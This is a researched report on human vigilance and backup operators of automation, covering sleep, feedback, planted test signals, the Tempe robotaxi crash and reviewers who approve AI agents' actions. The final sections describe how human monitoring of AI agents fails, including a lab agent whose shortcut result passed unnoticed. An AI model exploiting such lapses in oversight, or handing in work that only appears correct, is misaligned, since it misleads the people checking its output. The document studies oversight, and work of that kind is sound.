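People can recover quickly from a single long period awake. Rosa and colleagues reported in 1983 that people who had been awake for 40 hours performed normally again after four hours of sleep, and those who had been awake for 64 hours did so after eight. This does not show that one good night's sleep makes up for weeks of short sleep.

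Changing when people sleep can impair detection even if they sleep long enough. When Taub and Berger shifted people's usual eight hours of sleep several hours earlier or later, those people became worse at detecting signals. An operator who has just switched from day to night shifts may therefore monitor badly even after eight hours in bed.

A nap before or during a night shift can help. In Philip and colleagues' *The Effects of Coffee and Napping on Nighttime Highway Driving* (2006), 12 young men driving on a motorway at night drifted across lane markings less often after a half-hour nap. But an operator who has just woken may be too groggy to take over, so somebody else should stay on watch until the grogginess passes.

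### Feedback

Feedback can show cautious monitors that they are missing signals and give bored ones a reason to keep trying. It reduced the decline in performance in Mackworth's experiments and in two of the three by Robison and colleagues. Those tasks had frequent signals, but feedback can have the opposite effect when signals are rare.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. People became much more cautious about reporting targets when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not change consistently. This shift was larger by nearly one standard deviation in experiments that gave feedback after every picture, probably because most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. If one event in 1,000 is a signal, a monitor who never reports anything will hear "correct" 999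 times and "wrong" once.

These comparisons were between experiments that may have differed in other ways, and the size of the effect is very uncertain. But more direct tests have shown an effect in the same direction. In a road-hazard task by Song and Wolfe, people became more cautious about rare hazards only when they received feedback.

Less frequent summaries might avoid this problem, but Caruso and colleagues had data on them from only one publication. In a simulated breast-screening task, Kunar and colleagues gave people summaries that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed, and people then reported too many cancers. Employers who copied this method would have to mislead their staff, who might stop believing any of their scores once they found out.

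Showing people where they have looked does not reliably help either. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that this feedback seemed to improve detection of rare targets in one experiment, but in three follow-ups it did not, and it sometimes made performance worse.

Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer. If an operator overlooks a fault that corrects itself, nobody may find out. Planted signals solve this problem because the organisation knows when each one appeared.

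### Planted test signals

Many airports use threat image projection, software that adds fake weapons to the X-ray images of between 1 and 4 percent of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a fake threat, the system reveals that it was a test, and the screener inspects the bag again without it. Fake threats make targets seem more common, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare ones. Airports can also use them to measure each screener's hit rate, because real threats are far too rare for this.

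Laboratory experiments support using test signals but show an important limit. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 test displays, all containing a T, to 250 ordinary ones raised the proportion with a T to a quarter. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the test displays, and their false-alarm rate stayed below 2.2 percent.

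The researchers then asked 160 students to look for either a T or an O. When all the test displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in the tests. The overall hit rate in that experiment rose from 68 to 76 percent with test displays, but students did not inspect more of each display.

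Planted faults will therefore mainly help operators detect real faults that look similar. This is a serious limit for a backup operator, who may be needed most when something happens that the designers did not foresee. The students also improved while the test signals were still appearing, so the benefit may not last if an organisation stops planting them.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues provide the best evidence on real threats in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed 1.2 million images planted over four years at a European airport and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray screeners. The screeners found 79 percent of the real items and a higher share of the planted images.

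Screeners who did well on planted images also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher went with almost 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which is roughly the difference between a 79 percent and an 85 percent chance. Planted images are therefore a useful measure of who detects real threats, although they overstate everyone's ability. The study doesn't show that planted images help screeners detect real threats, because it had no comparison group that worked without them.

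An employer also needs many planted images to judge one person fairly. When the average hit rate was below 90 percent, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.9, which is better for decisions about individuals, required an average of 481 images.

Unrealistic images can undermine both uses. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their airport. They judged that 34 percent showed a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8 percent for threats added to a bag. Screeners who learn to spot these flaws may score well without getting better at finding weapons.

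Planting faults in other automated systems creates a further problem, because the operator may reasonably assume that a real failure is another test. If there are two planted faults an hour and one real failure every 5,000 hours, the operator will see 10,000 tests for every real failure. The organisation should therefore require the same first response to both, and make sure that this response is safe when nothing is wrong.

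### Brief extra tasks

In *Boring but Demanding* (2023), Mishler and Chen tested whether an occasional question could keep drivers attentive. At Old Dominion University, 117 people watched a 45-minute video of a drive with partial automation. A car passed in the opposite lane every two seconds. Participants had to press a key whenever one crossed the centre line, which 68 of the 1,350 cars did.

One group had no other task. Another heard eight simple general-knowledge questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles an hour. Overload theories of the vigilance decrement predict that both kinds of question will make it worse, especially the road questions, which also require looking. Underload theories predict that both kinds will help, the road questions most.

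Neither prediction was right. People who heard general-knowledge questions detected an average of 98.0 percent of the 68 hazards, compared with 94.5 percent in each of the other groups. But responses slowed over the drive in all three groups, from an average of about 1.03 seconds to 1.11, and the questions did not significantly affect this slowing.

Mishler and Chen concluded that both overload and underload contribute to the decline. In their view, the road questions made people more alert but also competed for their visual attention, and the two effects cancelled out. The answers to the road questions were always on the right, while the hazards came from the opposite lane, so people may also have learned to look in the wrong place.

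Other experiments suggest that an extra task helps only if it is short and does not overlap with the monitoring. Drory found in 1985 that a brief voice task every 15 minutes improved simulated truck driving. Pop and colleagues found no decline among people monitoring simulated air traffic when they had to click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace. But Helton and Russell found steeper declines when people had to remember letters or positions while they watched. Phone use also makes manual drivers worse at detecting hazards.

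Mishler and Chen never asked a question at the same moment as a hazard, but a real car could not guarantee that the two would stay separate. They also did not test whether the questions would still work after months of daily use, when drivers might answer them as automatically as they dismiss other prompts.

### Alertness devices and driver-monitoring cameras

Many trains have a device that applies the brakes unless the driver presses a button or pedal at intervals. It can detect a driver who has collapsed or fallen deeply asleep, but pressing a button does not prove that the driver is watching. Observers in the Clock Test who had to press a second key at every ordinary jump still showed the usual decline.

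Cameras in cars come closer to measuring attention by tracking the driver's head, eyes and eyelids. The car warns drivers if they look away for too long or seem drowsy. If the driver doesn't respond, the warning usually becomes more insistent, and the car may eventually slow down or switch off the automation.

Drivers can learn to satisfy attention reminders without watching the road more closely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove a Tesla with partial automation for a month. The car's reminders depended on force applied to the steering wheel, and drivers learned to respond before the reminders escalated, usually by nudging the wheel. The institute concluded that escalating reminders change behaviour, but that making drivers more attentive requires better safeguards.

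Drivers would find it harder to satisfy a camera by nudging the steering wheel. But a warning about gaze or posture would not have corrected the test-track drivers who watched an obstacle approach and believed the car would act.

Cameras are more likely to help with hazards that drivers miss because they are looking elsewhere. In the earlier example, looking away more under automation lowered a driver's detection rate by ten percentage points. Warnings that made drivers look at the road as much as they do in manual driving would recover all ten points only if drivers who look up because of a warning see as much as those who look up on their own. That assumption is probably optimistic.

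### Returning control to the operator at intervals

Adaptive automation varies how much work it does during a session. One version periodically returns a task to the operator, who then has to pay attention to it and can practise doing it by hand.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested whether a short period of manual control improves later monitoring in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). People in a simulated flight did two tasks by hand while automation monitored the engine instruments, and they had to catch the faults it missed. They detected few during the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the instruments by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they detected significantly more of the automation's failures than people whose instruments had stayed automated. The benefit was similar whether everyone in a group got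 the manual period or only those who were doing badly.

Scheduled periods of manual control address complacency directly, but the experiment lasted only 90 minutes and does not show how often an experienced operator would need them. Each return of control also carries risk, because steering can take a while to settle afterward. A car should therefore return control only on a quiet stretch of road and with plenty of warning. Scheduled takeovers are poorly suited to drivers who are drowsy or have lost the necessary skill.

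### Practising rare failures

Simulators let operators practise handling failures that are too rare or dangerous to rehearse on the real system. This practice can improve every step from recognising the failure to restoring stable control, whereas most of the other remedies only help people notice the failure.

Drivers improve quickly with practice. In experiments, they take over faster the second time than the first, and they get faster at catching silent failures within a single drive. But these results don't show how much of the improvement would remain after a year. Manual skills fade without use, so operators need regular practice.

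When practice is scheduled, people know that a failure is coming. Unannounced drills avoid this, as covert tests do at airports. Covert tests check the whole response, including the bag search, and remind staff that threats can be real. But they are expensive, and screeners in the four-year airport study averaged only about 2.5 tests each.

Training can also help people recognise faults. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people monitor better after training in which they receive cues to the signals or learn whether their answers were right. If operators have to compare a reading with a remembered standard, displaying the standard beside the reading may be simpler than training them.

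### Caffeine and other stimulants

Caffeine can reduce sleepiness for a few hours. In the night-driving experiment by Philip and colleagues, coffee reduced how often drivers drifted across lane markings. But caffeine can't replace lost sleep, and a dose late in a shift may spoil the sleep the operator needs before the next one. Prescription stimulants have side effects and need medical supervision, so an employer should not build a schedule around them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which whiffs of peppermint improved detection, although people found the task just as demanding.

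### Matching remedies to faults

The table lists the main fault each remedy addresses. "Laboratory only" includes simulators and means that no field evidence discussed here shows improved detection or takeover.

| Remedy | Main fault addressed | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Short breaks and rotation | Lapses | Laboratory only; no gain in detection for screeners in a simulated task |
| Enough sleep at regular times, and naps | Lapses | Laboratory, air crews and night driving |
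| Feedback | Caution, but may increase it when signals are rare | Laboratory only |
| Planted signals | Caution, and weak sensitivity to similar signals | Laboratory only; airport data support their use as a measure |
| Brief spoken questions | Lapses and caution | Laboratory only |
| Attention reminders and cameras | Lapses, especially looking away | Road evidence that reminders change behaviour, but not that drivers detect more hazards |
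| Periodic manual control | Lapses in checking due to complacency, and possibly lost skill | Laboratory only |
| Practice of rare failures | Lost skill and slow takeover | Laboratory only |
| Clearer displays and training with cues | Weak sensitivity | Laboratory only |
| Caffeine | Lapses due to sleepiness | Night driving |

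## Estimating how much safety a backup operator adds

The value of a backup operator depends on how often the automation fails as well as on how well the operator responds. An assessor can combine the two in one estimate:

unhandled failures per hour = failure rate × (1 − P(noticed) × P(in time, if noticed) × P(correct, if in time)).

The three probabilities cover the five links of a successful takeover. "In time" means the operator understands the failure, chooses an action and starts it early enough to work. "Correct" means the action suits the failure and restores stable control.

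### When better automation gives a worse total

The table applies the formula to three invented systems.

| Automation fails once in | Share of failures handled | One unhandled failure in | Hours of watching per failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 98% | 5,000 hours | 102 |
| 1,000 hours | 70% | 3,333 hours | 1,429 |
| 100,000 hours | 40% | 167,000 hours | 250,000 |

The second system fails a tenth as often as the first but has more unhandled failures, because the operator mishandles 30 percent of its failures instead of 2 percent. To match the first system's total, the operator would have to handle 80 percent of the second system's failures.

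Such a reversal has a limit. Automation that fails less than once in 5,000 hours is safer than the first system even if its operator does nothing. Similarly, if an operator handles only 70 percent of failures, making the automation more than 3.3 times as reliable must improve overall safety. The reversal is therefore mainly a risk when a very good operator gets much worse.

The last column shows what the operator contributes. If an hour of watching costs $40, preventing one failure costs about $4,000 with the first system and $10 million with the third. Even $10 million may be worthwhile if a failure could kill several people.

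The formula leaves out harm that operators cause by taking over when nothing is wrong. If the third operator did this once every 100 hours, and one in 2,500 of these takeovers ended in a crash as bad as an unhandled failure, the crashes would cancel the operator's entire benefit.

Different kinds of failure also need separate estimates. Suppose a car with conditional automation alerts the driver to 95 percent of its failures, and the driver handles 97 percent of those but only 25 percent of the silent ones. The driver then handles about 93 percent of all failures, but more than half of the unhandled ones are silent, even though only 5 percent of all failures are.

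The share of failures an operator handles can also fall when the operator hasn't changed. If engineers fix the obvious faults first, the remaining ones are harder to notice. The lower share is then not a sign of automation complacency, and the total number of unhandled failures still goes down.

### Five regions of supervision

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used the same reasoning for test drivers. They divided automation into five regions by how often it fails:

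| Region | Failures of the automation | What to expect of the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every few seconds | Should stop the test |
| 2 | Moderately frequent | Stays attentive, but may respond wrongly or tire |
| 3 | Infrequent | May lose focus and respond late or wrongly |
| 4 | Very infrequent, and the car detects most of them | Can cope well enough even if somewhat disengaged |
| 5 | Almost none | Hardly ever has to act, so performance is hard to assess |

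Koopman and Osyk considered the third region the most dangerous, because the automation still fails often enough to matter but too rarely to keep the supervisor alert. In one of their two scenarios, a supervised test car in this region is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. They concluded that companies should supervise test drivers more strictly as immature automation improves, even though it is tempting to relax supervision.

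The curves behind these scenarios are hypothetical. The complacency experiments support the idea that people check reliable automation too little, but they don't show how quickly performance falls as failures become rarer. In one of them, people did no better when the automation failed more often. A dangerous middle region is plausible, but nobody has measured where it begins or how much worse it is.

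### How many tests it takes to prove a low miss rate

An operator with a true miss rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 independent tests without a miss. If an operator catches all 300 planted failures, the miss rate is therefore below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the operator misses one, reaching the same conclusion takes about 470 tests. Showing the 98 percent detection rate in the first invented case would take about 150 tests without a miss.

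If the automation fails once in 1,000 hours, observing how operators respond to 300 real failures would take 300,000 hours, or 150 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. An organisation that plants a failure every ten hours needs only 3,000 hours, but its operators will probably be more watchful than operators who almost never see a failure. Surprising each person only once avoids this problem but requires 300 people.

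The tests must also cover the whole response, from noticing a fault to taking over. If operators only press a button when they notice a planted fault, 300 successes don't show whether they can take over.

Showing that operators perform poorly takes fewer trials than showing that they perform well. If operators mishandle 15 of 50 planted failures, their true mishandling rate is probably between about 19 and 44 percent, which is enough to rule out a claim that they handle 98 percent of failures.

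An assessor could instead test the operator and the automation together. To show with 95 percent confidence that the two have no more than one unhandled failure per 167,000 hours, the assessor would need about 500,000 hours of operation without one. Engineers would probably change the software several times in that period, and the hours recorded before a change might no longer apply.

### The Tempe crash

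On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found several failures by the company as well as by the operator.

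According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles an hour. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could reduce the force of a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the operator to intervene.

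The operator's phone records show that she was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and did not look up until about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. At 45 miles an hour, a driver who takes 1.8 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 65 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in a little over three seconds at that speed. The operator was looking down for almost all of the time when braking could have prevented the crash.

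The NTSB ruled out fatigue and drug use by the operator as factors. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is a reasonable interpretation, but we can't tell from one crash whether the car's earlier performance led her to stop watching the road or whether she would have watched the show anyway.

Uber had previously put two operators in each car. The NTSB found that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard, although a new tablet display had made monitoring simpler. Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, made the Volvo systems available and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

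The company already had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. It could have used them to estimate, with little effort, how often operators were watching. If it had checked 300 random moments from many shifts and found operators looking at their phones in 30, it would have known that operators would miss roughly 10 percent of very brief hazards for that reason alone.

### Safety monitors in robotaxis

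More recent records come from robotaxis that carry a human supervisor. Tesla started a service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and had reported 14 crashes after about eight months (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). In January 2026 it began offering some rides without a safety monitor (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin*, 2026).

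Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla made its descriptions of 17 crashes public in May 2026, and that a safety monitor was in the car every time. The monitors did not necessarily fail in all 17. In one of the descriptions reprinted by EVWire, another driver ran into the back of a stationary Tesla, which a monitor could hardly have prevented. The average speed in the crashes was 5.9 miles an hour.

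Fortune (2026) calculated about one crash per 57,000 miles from the first 14 crashes. The mileage is partly a guess, because it extrapolates from about 700,000 paid miles through November to more than 800,000 by mid-January.

These records omit the crashes that monitors prevented, so even a better mileage figure would not show how much the monitors helped. Suppose all 17 crashes came from failures that a monitor could have handled. If the monitors prevented 17 other crashes, they handled half of the dangerous failures, but if they prevented 1,683, they handled 99 percent.

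In two of the 17 crashes, a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help because the car would not move forward. The remote operator took control, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour after a monitor asked for help with navigation. Electrek also describes a later crash under remote control in Houston.

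In the first two cases, somebody had already noticed the problem and asked for help, so the remote operators failed at controlling the car. Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators intervene, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often they crash.

Crashes at another company, Avride, involved failures that left operators too little time to intervene. In May 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead and hit stationary objects. An operator in the driver's seat was supervising the car in every crash. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. According to Carrier Management (2026), Avride replied that most of the cars were moving slowly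 and that other road users had triggered many of the events.

Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), sudden sideways movements could leave the operator with "inadequate time to intervene effectively". Avride had already restricted such movements, which lowers the failure rate, and then added a collision warning that may help operators respond in time. Closer attention alone would not have solved the problem, because even an attentive operator needs time to react.

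National records have similar limits. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, summarised 1,493 automated-vehicle crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. Among light vehicles, the share of crashes without a safety driver on board rose from 5 percent in 2021 to 89 percent in the first half of 2025, but driverless cars also travelled many more miles by then. Without separate mileage figures for vehicles with and without safety drivers, the data can't show whether safety drivers prevented crashes.

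Espeland's figures for sideswipes between vehicles going the same way are more suggestive. The automated car struck the other vehicle in 9 of 272 cases when the automation was still engaged, and in 8 of 24 when a safety driver had deliberately switched it off. Some of these takeovers may have caused the collision. But drivers also take over because a collision already looks likely, and that alone could produce the difference.

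### People who review AI agents

Some people now act as backups for AI agents. These programs take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out, for example by running code or editing files. Many prompt a person for permission before they act.

Approving queued actions differs from a continuous watch because the system holds each action until the reviewer responds. The reviewer can take as long as necessary, and a lapse usually delays the work instead of letting a fault through. The job is more like baggage screening, where the image stays on the screen and threats are rare. It also resembles the SART, a test in which people press a key by habit and must occasionally hold back. The main danger is that reviewers approve a harmful action without reading it properly.

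Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each among ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6 percent rejected it, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The fall resembles a vigilance decrement, but growing trust or a wish to finish could also explain it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic does not report how often they rejected safe commands, so we can't tell from the result how much was due to their level of caution and how much to their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most permission requests with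 an automatic check. Even so, 13.6 percent is so low that an assessor should not assume a reviewer will catch a dangerous command just because the agent has to ask.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. They probably think more about a plan than about one command among dozens. But they may also reject a plan because they want something else, so the difference does not show that they find more errors in plans.

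Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 percent. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

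Anthropic suggests that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when necessary. That may be true, but the number of interruptions is a poor measure of how many failures users catch. In a sample of interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop early. A user watching an agent that runs without asking for approval must also respond in time, because a harmful command may finish before anyone has read it.

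Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe how hard it can be to notice an agent's mistake even after the work is finished. They did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result was close enough to the right answer to pass. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they examined how the agent had done the work.

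Such a review can be difficult even with a full record. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents, leaving a log of 7,230 words. One biologist preferred a simple graph of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should move in opposite phase. If they didn't, he knew at once that something was wrong. But the graph could still look plausible if the agent had attached every label one video frame early or late.

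Passi and Singh also argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent. Their examples show how errors escape notice, but fieldwork in one laboratory can't show how often this happens or whether it gets worse as agents improve.

### Paying people to check reliable AI

Reviewers may also check less because careful checking rarely finds an error. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI makes fewer errors. An employer may then rationally delay using the better AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

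*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general version of the result. The AI makes an error with probability *p*, and a reviewer who puts in effort *e* catches it with probability *q*(*e*). The final output is therefore wrong with probability

*p* × (1 − *q*(*e*)).

This has the same structure as the formula for unhandled failures. If the employer pays only for correct outputs, a reviewer who makes no effort still gets paid whenever the AI is right. As *p* approaches zero, the payment needed to get the reviewer to make any effort grows without limit.

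A simplified example shows why. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and catches 80 percent of errors. The reviewer gets a bonus for each correct output. Checking raises the chance of the bonus by 0.8 × *p*, so the bonus must be at least

$1 / (0.8 × *p*).

The bonus is $12.50 if one output in ten is wrong. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it is $1,250, and the reviewer would collect it for almost every output. Yet each check saves the employer an average of only $8 if an error costs $10,000. The employer could cut the reviewer's basic pay to offset the bonus, but a single missed error would then cost the reviewer $1,250, which few people would accept.

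Planting errors could make careful checking much cheaper to reward. If the employer plants an error in one output in 20 and pays $25 for each one the reviewer catches, a careful check earns the reviewer an average of $1, which is also the employer's average cost per output. However, reviewers might learn to look only for the kinds of error the employer plants.

It also helps if people can predict where the AI is weak. Suppose all its errors occur in a tenth of its tasks and the reviewer knows which ones. Errors are then ten times as common in those tasks as they are overall, so the bonus needed falls from $1,250 to $125, and the employer has to pay it for only a tenth of the outputs. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies the opposite case, where workers misjudge the AI's capability and put their effort in the wrong place.

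These models assume that people weigh pay against effort, but professional pride or concern for others may also motivate real reviewers to check. Some experimental evidence suggests that incentives matter. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses adjusted to the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also increased mental load and reduced the number of tasks people completed. Such bonuses could also lead people to rely less on the AI when it was clearly better than they were.
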